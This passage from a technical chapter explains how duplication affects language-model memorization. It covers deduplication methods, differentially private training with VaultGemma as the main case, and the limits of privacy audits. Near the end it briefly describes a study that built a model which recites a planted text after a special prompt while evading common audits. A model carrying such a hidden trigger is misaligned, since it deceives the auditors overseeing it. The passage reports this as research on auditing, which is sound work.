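Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found a steeper relation when models generated text without a prompt from the training data. The models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about a thousand times as often as a passage with one. The two results are compatible because the probability of a 50-token passage rises a thousandfold when the average probability of its tokens rises by only about 15 percent.

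Counting copies in existing data has a weakness because heavily repeated text also tends to be simple. Carlini and colleagues found that T5, a family of models trained to fill in missing words, reproduced passages with 138 to 158 copies more reliably than passages with 159 to 196, apparently because most of the first group consisted of blank space. To check their GPT-Neo results, they gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which was trained on different data. GPT-2 completed about 6 percent of the passages, compared with 40 percent for a GPT-Neo model of similar size, so most of GPT-Neo's completions did come from memorization. But the comparison can't separate the effect of extra copies from the effect of the type of text that tends to be copied.

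### Inserting passages on purpose

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by randomly assigning how often each passage occurred. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text, once without additions and once with inserted book passages, invented biographies, chats and test questions. They assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and first deleted any matching web documents to keep these counts accurate. The insertions made up only 0.08 percent of the smaller dataset.

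Memorization again increased with the number of copies and with model size, and the larger model showed it with fewer copies. For passages from little-read books in the largest model, a membership inference test based on average token probabilities scored 0.54 for passages inserted once, where 0.5 is guessing, 0.56 with 4 copies, 0.73 with 16 and 0.996 with 64. Exact recall took more copies to appear than a detectable trace did. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller dataset, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably raised its probability, but exact continuations became more common only from 16 copies.

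Models trained on the larger dataset memorized inserted passages less on nearly every test, even when the number of copies was the same. A passage inserted 256 times occurs about once per 390 million tokens in the 100-billion-token dataset and about once per 2 billion tokens in the larger one. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend diluting sensitive text by training on more data. This should help with a password that sits on one web page, but less with a famous speech, because a larger crawl will usually pick up more copies of the speech.

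Memorization also depended on when the copies appeared in training. When the insertions appeared only in the first quarter of a 1-billion-parameter model's training, the tests no longer detected them at the end. When all the copies appeared in the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they were spread evenly. Wei and colleagues describe their tests as lower bounds on memorization, so the early passages might still have been recoverable by other means.

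*Hubble* is the best evidence on what an extra copy does, but its models and datasets are small by current standards. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, nearly 48 times as many as the largest *Hubble* dataset. The effects probably run in the same direction at that scale, but recall may begin at a different number of copies, since larger models lower that number and larger datasets raise it.

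### Finding repeated strings

Lee and colleagues developed two deduplication methods that many developers have since adopted. The first finds any string of at least 50 tokens that occurs more than once, even if the documents containing it have nothing else in common. It does this by sorting the text, because comparing every pair of documents would take far too long.

The program begins by joining all the documents into one sequence. Every position starts a suffix, which is the text from that position to the end. The program sorts the suffixes alphabetically and stores only their starting positions, in a list called a suffix array. For the word "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin alike end up next to each other, so "ana" and "anana" are neighbors, which shows that "ana" occurs twice. A single pass down the list therefore finds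 every pair of neighbors that share their first 50 tokens, and the program deletes the shared string from one of the two places. The time needed grows only in proportion to the amount of text.

Such repeated strings made up 7.18 percent of the tokens in C4 and 19.4 percent in RealNews, a collection of news articles. But the method requires an unbroken match, so it can miss pages that a company generates from a template if a city or a date changes every few words.

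### Finding near-copies with hashing

The second method compares whole documents approximately. It represents a document by its set of n-grams, which are runs of $n$ consecutive tokens or characters, and measures the similarity of two documents $A$ and $B$ by the share of their n-grams that they have in common, known as the Jaccard index:

$$S = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

MinHash estimates $S$ without comparing the full sets. A hash function assigns each n-gram a fixed, random-looking number, and the program keeps the smallest number in each document. Every n-gram that occurs in either document has the same chance of getting the smallest number overall, and the two documents have the same minimum only if that n-gram occurs in both. The chance of a match is therefore $S$. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a list of minimums, and the fraction of entries that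 agree between two lists estimates $S$.

Comparing the lists pair by pair would still be too slow, because 100 million documents form about $5 \times 10^{15}$ pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons. The program cuts each list into $r$ bands of $b$ numbers and, for each band, puts documents with the same $b$ numbers into the same bucket. Two documents become a candidate pair if they share at least one bucket. All $b$ numbers in a band agree with probability $S^b$, so every band fails with probability $(1-S^b)^r$, and the program detects the pair with probability

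$$P = 1-(1-S^b)^r$$

Karimi Mahabadi, Satheesh and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-CC-Math*, used $b = 13$ and $r = 20$ for a dataset of mathematical web pages, with the aim of catching documents with a similarity of at least 0.8. For a pair at exactly 0.8, one band agrees with probability $0.8^{13} \approx 0.055$, and the chance that at least one of 20 does so is $1 - 0.945^{20} \approx 0.68$. Almost a third of such pairs escape. Lee and colleagues used 20 numbers per band and 450 bands, which means computing 9,000 numbers per document instead of 260:

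| Similarity S | Detected with b = 13, r = 20 | Detected with b = 20, r = 450 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 68% | 99.5% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 30% |
| 0.6 | 3% | 2% |

The extra computation makes the cutoff much sharper, but it doesn't help with pairs at 0.6, which neither setting is meant to catch. Lee and colleagues then checked each candidate pair by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other, and grouped the confirmed pairs into clusters. Most clusters in C4 contained two documents, but one contained 250,933.

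Requiring a similarity of 0.8 is strict, because one small edit changes several n-grams. For example, a document of 100 tokens has 96 overlapping 5-grams. Replacing ten tokens that are well apart alters five 5-grams per token, so the two versions share only 46 of their 146 distinct 5-grams, and $S$ is about 0.32. A reader would call them the same text, but with $b = 13$ and $r = 20$ the program would detect such a pair only about six times in a million.

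Document-level hashing also misses quotations. Two 1,000-token articles that share only a 200-token quotation have a similarity of about 0.11. The suffix array would find the quotation because it is longer than 50 tokens. This is a good reason to use both methods.

### The effect on trained models

Lee and colleagues trained three 1.5-billion-parameter models, one on the original C4 and one on each deduplicated version. They generated 100,000 texts from each model without a prompt and counted the tokens that were part of a 50-token string copied from the training data. The table gives these tokens as a percentage of all generated tokens. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

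| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.926 | 1.571 |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.189 | 0.264 |
| Repeated strings removed | 0.138 | 0.168 |

Deduplication reduced copying by a factor of 10 to 14 after one epoch and 6 to 9 after two. Copying increased in both deduplicated models during the second epoch, possibly because a second epoch repeats every passage, even in deduplicated data. This explanation is uncertain because copying fell slightly in the original model. The deduplicated models predicted new text as well as the original model did, and sometimes better, although they were trained on less text.

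The models copied more when prompted with text from the training data. Given the first 32 tokens of a document that had duplicates in C4, the original model reproduced the continuation nearly word for word over 40 percent of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so much less often, but they still copied these documents more than documents that never had duplicates, which suggests that some duplicates had survived.

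In the same three models, Carlini and colleagues found that removing repeated strings lowered the extractable share from 3.6 to 1.2 percent among passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, but did not help for passages with more than about 100 copies. They suspect that the deduplication software missed some copies, since any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to be approximate. This would affect the most repeated passages most, because a program that misses 2 percent of 5,000 near-copies leaves 100 in the data.

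In the same study, Carlini and colleagues also compared GPT-Neo with Meta's OPT models, which were trained on a deduplicated dataset that overlaps with the Pile. The results were more encouraging, with even the 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproducing less of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model. But Meta had also left out parts of the Pile and added other sources, so the researchers could not tell how much of the difference came from deduplication.

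### How much near-copies add

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) show in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that near-copies of a passage reinforce one another's memorization, so the ones deduplication misses still matter. They measure the effect of an altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy. For example, if nine altered copies of a passage contribute as much to its memorization as six exact copies would, each altered copy counts for about two thirds of an exact one.

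They report that a near-copy with about ten edits per 100 tokens can count for 0.6 to 0.8 of an exact copy. The size of the effect depended on the type of edit. With ten of every 100 tokens replaced, a copy counted for 0.60 to 0.65, depending on the model, and with half the tokens replaced, it still counted for 0.13 to 0.19. Adding one random token after every 20 lowered the figure less, to 0.83. Reversing the order of only a tenth of the token pairs lowered it more, to about 0.53.

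The experiment was quite artificial. Shilov and colleagues generated passages of 100 tokens with a language model and inserted each one into a public-domain book, once in its original form and nine times in altered form. They then trained four existing models, with about 1 to 3 billion parameters, on 100 such books for one epoch. The passages made up about 1 percent of the text, a far higher concentration than in *Hubble*. The figures come from membership inference, so they measure how much easier it became to detect that the model had seen the passage. Shilov and colleagues also tested near-verbatim extraction and report that near-copies contributed similarly.

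Real training data contains many such near-copies. SlimPajama, a dataset of 627 billion tokens, contains more than 700,000 sequences with at least 1,000 exact copies each, even after document-level deduplication removed almost half of its bytes. Shilov and colleagues took 100 sequences with about 1,000 copies each and searched 5 percent of the dataset for similar ones. Extrapolating from this sample, they estimate that each sequence has another 4,000 near-copies within 14 edits. If each near-copy counts for at least 0.6 of an exact copy, they add more than 2,000 copies' worth of exposure to the 1,000 exact copies, although nobody has tested whether the fractions still hold at such numbers. Some near-copies come from Wikipedia articles on French communes, which differ in little more than the name and a few facts.

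Removing every string that shares 50 consecutive tokens with one of these sequences would still leave about 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits. A developer could lower the threshold to 20 tokens, but that would delete a lot of ordinary text and leave gaps in many documents. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye found in *Mosaic Memory* (2024) that almost 30 percent of repeated sequences in the Pile have at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced. Older measurements that count only exact copies therefore underestimate how often a model has seen a passage.

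Paraphrases contributed much less to memorization than near-copies did. A paraphrase written by one of three language models contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and paraphrases that kept more of the original word sequences contributed more. A copy with 15 of every 100 tokens replaced by random ones, which ruins the meaning, contributed 0.43 times as much as an exact copy. The models were memorizing token sequences much more than the passage's meaning.

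Wei and colleagues trained some *Hubble* models on many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies, and the models could still supply personal details. When the prompt gave only a name, the larger model did better after training on paraphrases than after training on many exact copies. Rewording repeated text may therefore preserve a fact while weakening the memory of any one wording. This is useful for encyclopedia entries but doesn't protect private facts such as a person's address.

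### Completing text that is not in the training data

A model can sometimes complete a passage even if every copy was deleted from its training data, because some passages are so predictable that the model doesn't need to have seen them. The 6 percent of Pile passages that GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases.

A model can also learn a less predictable passage in pieces. Shilov and colleagues cut their passages into 20-token fragments and scattered these at random through the training text, so the model was unlikely to see any two together. A full set of fragments contributed 0.48 times as much to memorization as an exact copy. With 10-token fragments, the figure was 0.31. A model could memorize a speech in much the same way if hundreds of articles quoted it one sentence at a time, and a filter that looks for 50-token matches would not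 find the quotations.

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified passages that a model could complete, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed some of them, helped by near-copies and shorter overlapping pieces that remained in the data. The researchers also built datasets that contain no long run of a chosen text but still teach a model to complete it.

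An exact completion is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a developer trained on a particular document, at least when the text is short or widely quoted. It remains strong evidence for long stretches of ordinary prose, as the tests on books published after training showed. The result also complicates removal, because a developer trying to improve on the retrained reference has to decide how small a fragment still counts as the passage.

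### Deliberate repetition and single exposures

Deduplication guarantees only fewer exposures to the copies it detects. Developers often add exposures back on purpose, because repeating good text can improve a model. *K2-V2* (2025), the technical report on an open model with 70 billion parameters, describes using global deduplication to remove all duplicates, so that any repetition in training would be intentional, and then repeating documents according to their quality. The report recommends the number of years a document has stayed on the web as a simple sign of quality. This is sensible for training, but it gives extra exposures to long-lived, well-regarded pages, which are the ones other people are most likely to have copied or quoted.

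Deduplication also does not limit what a model can memorize from one exposure, though the evidence so far suggests that this is usually little. In the largest *Hubble* model, membership inference barely beat guessing for items inserted once, and Carlini and colleagues found that models of up to 6 billion parameters rarely memorized text they had seen once. But other models may memorize more. Carlini and colleagues expected much larger models to memorize many passages that appear only a handful of times, and *Hubble* models trained on the smaller dataset answered more questions correctly on three benchmarks after seeing the test items once. A model may also memorize a single copy better if it appears near the end of training rather than near the beginning.

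Deduplication does not protect a bank password or medical record that occurs only once. To protect it, a developer must either find and delete it before training or limit how much the model can learn from any one record. Differential privacy limits this learning, but its guarantee weakens when a record occurs many times, so developers who use it still have reason to remove duplicates first.

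## Differentially private training and what its guarantee covers

Differential privacy is a property of procedures that involve chance, such as an old survey technique. Before answering a yes-or-no question about an embarrassing behavior, each respondent secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they tell the truth. If it lands heads, they flip again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes therefore says "yes" three times in four, and someone whose true answer is no says it one time in four. A "yes" is weak evidence about the person who gave it, but the coin flips average out across thousands of respondents, so the researcher can still estimate how common the behavior is.

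Differentially private training adds random noise while the model learns, so that it picks up patterns shared by many records but few details of any single record.

### The definition

Take a training algorithm $M$ and two datasets, $D$ and $D'$, that differ in one record. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible results,

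$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta$$

The probabilities come from the random choices made during training. Epsilon limits how much more likely one record can make any result. In the survey, the largest ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Delta is a small allowance for cases where the ratio exceeds the limit set by epsilon. It has to be far below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of records, because an algorithm that published one record at random would meet the definition with $\delta = 1/n$.

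The inequality holds for every set $S$, so a developer doesn't have to predict how someone will attack the model. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard training method. It assumes an attacker who has the weights, knows exactly how training worked and may control all the other records.

### What the bound means for recitation

To apply the definition to memorization, let $S$ be the set of models that give a certain passage an extraction probability of at least 0.001, the threshold used in the tests on whole books. Suppose the passage occurs in one record, and that training without this record would produce a model in $S$ with probability $q$. Training with the record then produces a model in $S$ with probability at most $e^{\varepsilon}q+\delta$. For Google's VaultGemma model, which has $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\delta = 1.1\times10^{-10}$,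 this bound is about $7.4q + 1.1\times10^{-10}$.

For ordinary prose that appears nowhere else, $q$ is nearly zero, so even a model trained on the record has almost no chance of memorizing the passage. For a Bible verse, $q$ may be close to 1, and the bound then sets no limit. That is reasonable, because the model would have learned the verse from other records anyway.

The same reasoning works for a single output. A model that has never seen a random ten-digit phone number has a 1 in $10^{10}$ chance of guessing it. Training on one record that contains the number can raise that chance to at most 8.5 in $10^{10}$.

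Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, turned this into a rule for how unpredictable a secret must be. Let $H_\infty$ be its min-entropy, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability of the likeliest value. If $\delta = 0$, an attacker who may submit $m$ guesses succeeds with probability at most $\tau$ (for $\tau$ up to one half) whenever

$$H_\infty \;\ge\; \varepsilon\log_2 e + \log_2(m/\tau)$$

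With $\varepsilon = 2$ and $\tau = 0.001$, the secret needs 12.9 bits to be safe against one guess and 32.8 bits to be safe against a million. A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits, which is enough for both cases, though a real phone number has fewer because area codes are predictable. A random four-digit PIN has 13.3 bits, which is enough only against a single guess. Che and colleagues count everything the attacker already knows toward the starting probability, including related text elsewhere in the training data.

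Differential privacy protects easily guessed secrets much less. If a record contains the answer to a yes-or-no question that an outsider would get right half the time, $\varepsilon = 2$ allows the success rate to rise to about 93 percent. This epsilon practically rules out reciting an unseen paragraph, but it can still allow a fairly confident guess about whether someone has a disease.

### Private gradient descent

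Ordinary training adjusts the weights after each batch of examples, using a gradient, a list of numbers that gives the direction to shift each weight. DP-SGD, the method of Abadi and colleagues, changes this process in a few places.

The program picks each record for a batch independently, with a small probability $q$. It computes a separate gradient $g_i$ for every record in the batch instead of one for the whole batch, and then clips each gradient, which means shortening it if its length exceeds a limit $C$:

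$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/C)}$$

With $C = 1$, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size, and one of length 0.3 stays as it is. No record, however surprising, can now push the weights by more than $C$ in one step. The program adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma C$, drawn separately for every weight. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size $L$ and uses the result to update the model:

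$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Bigl(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal N(0,\sigma^2C^2 I)\Bigr)$$

When a grammatical rule appears in thousands of the batch's records, their gradients add up in the same direction, and the sum stands out from the noise. A phrase found in only one record affects a single gradient of length at most $C$, which the noise can hide.

Every step reveals a little about the records in the batch, so the developer has to add up the leakage over the whole run. Abadi and colleagues do this with the privacy loss, the logarithm of how much likelier an outcome $o$ is with the record than without it:

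$$c(o) = \ln\frac{\Pr[M(D)=o]}{\Pr[M(D')=o]}$$

The loss is random because the noise is. It is sometimes large in one step but hardly ever in every step, so adding up the worst cases would greatly overstate the total. The researchers instead bound $\alpha(\lambda) = \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda c}]$ for each step. These bounds can simply be added, and the sum gives the final guarantee:

$$\delta = \min_\lambda \exp\Bigl(\sum_t \alpha_t(\lambda) - \lambda\varepsilon\Bigr)$$

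For suitable settings, epsilon grows in proportion to $q\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the number of steps, so four times as many steps only double it. In the paper's example, each of 10,000 steps uses 1 percent of the data ($q = 0.01$), with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$. The method's tighter proof gives $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, while the best earlier theorem gave 9.34 for the same training run. This lowers the limit on how much one record can multiply a probability from more than 11,000 to about 3.5.

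### Repeated text

If a passage occurs in $k$ records, a dataset without it differs from the original in $k$ places. Removing the records one at a time gives a chain of $k$ neighboring datasets, and each link multiplies the allowed probability by $e^{\varepsilon}$ and adds another $\delta$. If $p_0$ is the probability of some result without any of the copies, the probability with all of them is at most

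$$p_k \;\le\; e^{k\varepsilon}p_0 + \delta\,\bigl(1+e^{\varepsilon}+\dots+e^{(k-1)\varepsilon}\bigr)$$

This is called group privacy. The table applies it to the random ten-digit phone number, with VaultGemma's epsilon and delta:

| Records containing the number | Largest factor $e^{k\varepsilon}$ | Limit on the chance of reciting it in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.00000000085 |
| 2 | 55 | 0.0000000064 |
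| 5 | 22,000 | 0.0000026 |
| 10 | 490 million | 0.057 |
| 13 | 200 billion | none |

The guarantee is strong for one copy of a text but nearly useless for ten. A long passage is harder to guess than a phone number, but this extends the protection by only a few copies. If a model trained without the passage would produce it once in $10^{15}$ attempts, training on ten copies still limits the probability to about 0.8 percent, nearly all of it from the delta terms. At 13 copies, the guarantee no longer sets any limit.

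These are worst cases, and actual training usually stays far below them. Che and colleagues proved that, for a related measure of memorization, the $k\varepsilon$ rule is somewhat too pessimistic for two or more copies, though the correction changes little once $k\varepsilon$ is large. Every near-copy that escapes deduplication counts as another record.

### What counts as one record

The definition doesn't specify what counts as a record. The developer chooses this unit of privacy, and the choice can matter as much as epsilon.

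Suppose the unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee covers a private detail in one forum post at full strength, but it barely covers an address that appears on 30 pages. A novel of 100,000 tokens fills about 98 sequences, so a name or phrase that recurs throughout the book also counts as many copies, even if the book occurs only once.

If the unit is a document, a whole novel is one record, but a second copy on another website is a separate record. If the unit is a person, the guarantee covers everything that person contributed, however often they repeated themselves. The algorithm then has to clip the combined contribution of all of a person's records, which leaves less for the model to learn from. It also needs to know whose data each record is. A company can usually tell this for its customers' messages, but a web crawl has no reliable list of who wrote each page. Even such a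 list would not fully solve the problem, because a person's address may appear in text written by dozens of other people.

Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain in *VaultGemma*, a post on Google's research blog, that under their sequence-level guarantee, the model essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, though it can generally supply a fact that occurs in many. They consider per-user protection the better choice wherever developers can match data to users.

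### Later training cannot weaken the guarantee

Anything computed from a differentially private model, without looking at the protected data again, has the same guarantee as the model. This is the post-processing property, and the proof takes one line. If $g$ is any function of the finished model and $S$ any set of results, then

$$\Pr[g(M(D))\in S] = \Pr[M(D)\in g^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D')\in g^{-1}(S)]+\delta$$

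where $g^{-1}(S)$ is the set of models that $g$ turns into a result in $S$. A random $g$ is a random choice among fixed functions, so the inequality holds for it too.

The guarantee of differentially private training still holds after fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, weight compression or a million prompts, provided these steps don't use the private data again. If private pretraining limited how easily a passage that appeared once could be extracted, benign fine-tuning cannot make extraction easier than the original bound allows. After identical further training, a model trained on the record and one trained without it still differ by no more than epsilon and delta allow. Removal is judged by the same comparison, and certified unlearning methods are designed to give a similar bound after a developer deletes data from a model.

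The property has two limits. It preserves only the guarantee that already existed, and a passage with 13 copies in the pretraining data had none. It also covers only the pretraining data, so a privately pretrained model can still memorize text it is fine-tuned on. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned four models, including the privately pretrained VaultGemma, on a mixture of tasks that contained email addresses and phone numbers repeated 1 to 50 times. After ordinary, non-private fine-tuning, VaultGemma completed 45.8 percent of the contact details that had appeared 50 times.

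Private fine-tuning doesn't protect text that the model memorized during pretraining. Many developers start from an ordinary pretrained model and use differential privacy only when they fine-tune it on sensitive data, so the guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. In *Position*, Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) warned that advertising a model as private when it was pretrained on web data could cause harm and erode public trust in differential privacy.

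The added noise doesn't seem to erase earlier knowledge as a side effect, either. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, with and without differential privacy, then had both versions write about subjects from Wikipedia articles in the pretraining data. The two versions did not differ significantly in accuracy. The experiment tested facts rather than exact wording, but it gives no reason to expect private fine-tuning to remove passages memorized in pretraining.

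### VaultGemma

VaultGemma is the largest model whose developer has published a differential privacy guarantee for all of its pretraining. The VaultGemma Team (2025) at Google trained the 1-billion-parameter model and released its weights. They used the same training data as for the non-private Gemma 2 27B, 13 trillion tokens of mostly English web documents, code and scientific articles. The guarantee is $\varepsilon \le 2$ and $\delta \le 1.1\times10^{-10}$ per sequence of 1,024 tokens.

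To form the sequences, the team split long documents and packed short ones together. They also sampled some documents up to seven times to train more on better sources, though for most sources a document appeared fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each repetition as a separate record. A passage from a document sampled seven times is therefore covered only by a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million, even if no one else on the web copied it. The random phone number would still be fairly safe, since the chance of producing it in one attempt would be at most about 0.00014, but this guarantee is much weaker than one with the headline figure of 2.

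The team ran the usual extraction test, prompting each model with 50-token prefixes from about a million training samples and comparing its output with the next 50 tokens. They counted both exact matches and outputs within an edit distance of 10 percent. They detected no memorization in VaultGemma but found some in all the non-private Gemma models. Newer non-private models showed less memorization than older ones, but VaultGemma used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2.

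The report compares VaultGemma's performance with Gemma 3 1B, a newer non-private model of the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

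The team compares VaultGemma's performance to that of non-private models from roughly five years earlier. The loss is largest on trivia, which requires many separate facts that each appear in relatively few places. On SIQA, a benchmark about everyday social situations, VaultGemma scored 46.16 and Gemma 3 scored 49.28. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two models differ in more than privacy.

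No developer appears to have released a larger privately pretrained language model since VaultGemma. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026), a June talk on fine-tuning models privately on companies' own data, still presented VaultGemma as the main demonstration at scale.

### Computing power and data

The noise explains most of the extra cost. In one of VaultGemma's training steps, a sum of about 518,000 clipped gradients, each no longer than $C$, competes with random noise of $0.61C$ in each of a billion directions. Taken together, this noise has a length of about $19{,}000C$. A larger batch strengthens the signal without adding noise to the sum. A larger model has more weights and therefore more noise in total. (The clipping limit doesn't grow with the model.)

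McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured these effects before Google trained VaultGemma. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters to fill in missing words, at 18 levels of noise and with none. They found that the loss depends mainly on the model's size, the number of steps and the noise-batch ratio, which is the noise in the average gradient after dividing by the batch size. This let them predict how best to use a given amount of computing power.

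When training uses $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, compared with 10 billion without privacy. The usual advice for non-private training is 20 tokens per parameter, but McKenna and colleagues recommend 1,000 to 100,000 for private training with epsilon between 1 and 10. VaultGemma is within this range, at 53,000 tokens per parameter. It trained for 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips and processed about 53 trillion tokens, or about four passes over the data.

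Adding computing power alone eventually stops improving the model. With 100 million people each contributing one sequence and $\varepsilon = 1$, the gains end at around $10^{20}$ operations and a model of 114 million parameters. Improving the model further requires data from more people or a larger $\varepsilon$. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally could take data from a billion people, $\varepsilon \approx 10$ and $10^{23}$ operations. They cite scaling laws for non-private training under which 2 billion examples would support a model about 20 times that size.

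Private training approaches ordinary training only slowly as $\varepsilon$ increases. Even at $\varepsilon = 1{,}000$, which offers no meaningful formal protection against membership inference, the best ratio of tokens to parameters behaved more like it does at $\varepsilon = 1$ than like it does without noise. A private counterpart to today's frontier models would therefore require vastly more data and computing power, or a better algorithm.

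### Rare groups and factual errors

The long-tail theorem predicts that private training reduces accuracy on rare cases, and this happens in image classifiers. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple two-layer network that private training produces a much higher error on atypical examples than on the data as a whole. Clipping shrinks the updates from which the network would learn unusual features, and noise obscures what remains. The paper's experiments with small networks on handwritten digits and tiny photographs agreed with the theory. It also cites a 2019 study by Bagdasaryan and others, in which private models lost more accuracy on minority classes than on majority ones.

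The corresponding failure in a language model is getting facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues gave several models the title of a Wikipedia article and had them write the text. A program split each output into single claims and checked them against the real article. The table gives the average percentage of claims that the article supported. The AI and science articles date from after 2020, so they were not in GPT-2 XL's training data, but they probably were in the training data of the Gemma models and VaultGemma.

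| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Older articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| GPT-2 XL 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

Gemma 2 2B had the same training data as VaultGemma but has twice as many parameters, so comparing VaultGemma with either newer Gemma model doesn't exactly isolate the effect of private training. Still, both beat VaultGemma by a clear margin on every set. On the science articles, VaultGemma did about as well as a 2019 model whose training data could not have included them.

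When these models failed to learn a fact, they wrote something false, though they could have said less. Ramesh and colleagues found that private fine-tuning spreads the probability for the next token over more candidates, which makes wrong names and dates more likely. In GPT-J, non-private fine-tuning on the AI articles raised the share of supported claims from 32.9 to 37.7 percent. After private fine-tuning, the share was 33.8 percent with $\varepsilon = 16$ and 31.6 percent with $\varepsilon = 8$, the latter no better than before fine-tuning.

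They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and varied how often each fact appeared. Without differential privacy, the pretrained model learned facts that occurred once per epoch. At $\varepsilon = 30$ it needed 60 occurrences per epoch, and at $\varepsilon = 13$ or below it learned none of the facts, even after seeing some of them 900 times over 15 epochs. The experiment used a small dataset and only five facts per frequency, so these thresholds won't carry over to large-scale pretraining. VaultGemma, for example, learned many facts at $\varepsilon = 2$ with a far larger batch. Still, the trend suggests that it is hard for a model to learn a rare fact without also memorizing its wording, because DP-SGD clips and adds noise to the gradients for both.

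### Proofs and tests

VaultGemma's privacy proof applies to every sequence in the training data and every possible attack, but it is strong only for text with very few copies. The memorization test can also detect recitation of repeated text, but only for the passages and prompts that the team tried. Finding nothing in a million random samples suggests a true rate below about 3 in a million. At that rate, almost 40,000 of the nearly 13 billion sequences in the 13 trillion training tokens could still be recitable. Random sampling also tends to miss heavily repeated passages, for which the proof's guarantee is weakest.

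In tests, differentially private training often protects data much better than its formal guarantee implies. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned their four models privately with $\varepsilon = 5$, they recovered none of the contact details in 9,600 attempts with greedy decoding, and none with ten random samples for each. Some of these details had 50 copies, for which group privacy allows a factor of $e^{250}$, too large to be a meaningful limit. The noise evidently matters even then, because clipping without it was unreliable. Clipping alone delayed recitation in some models, but in Gemma 3 1B it raised the rate at 50 copies from 61.7 to 83.3 percent.

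Some of this protection may arise because the models learned little overall. On a task with three possible answers, private fine-tuning lowered VaultGemma's accuracy from 54.1 to 32.4 percent, about what guessing would give. Gemma 2 2B's accuracy fell less, from 86.5 to 73.8 percent, and the model still recited nothing. Noor and colleagues used batches of only 64 examples and the same learning rate for private and non-private training, so better tuning of the private runs would probably preserve more accuracy but might also increase memorization. They also warn that stronger prompting or more samples could reveal leaks they missed.

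A dishonest developer could also train a model so that tests miss its memorized text. Che and colleagues built a model that recites a planted text verbatim after one special prompt, yet common audits based on token probabilities do not detect it. This requires control over the training run, so it is no reason to suspect an ordinary model, but it shows why a clean audit is weaker evidence than a proof about the training procedure.

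The proof applies only if the software does what the mathematics describes. In *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that many proofs cover the noisy sum of gradients, but the programs then divide that sum by the actual or expected batch size. If this divisor depends on the number of records, adding one record slightly changes the scale of the noise for every weight. Over many weights, these small differences can add up to a detectable signal. In one of their calculations, an attacker who detects a record in half the cases where it is present raises a false alarm in less than 20 percent of the cases where it is absent, although the published guarantee implied more than 40 percent.

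Wang and colleagues measured leakage above the stated bound in four published methods, three of which used Meta's widely used Opacus library. They ran their tests on small image datasets and did not test VaultGemma. VaultGemma's accounting compares a dataset with a copy in which an empty record replaces one of the originals, so the number of records stays the same, which should avoid this error.

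## Training losses and architectures that keep passages from being learned whole

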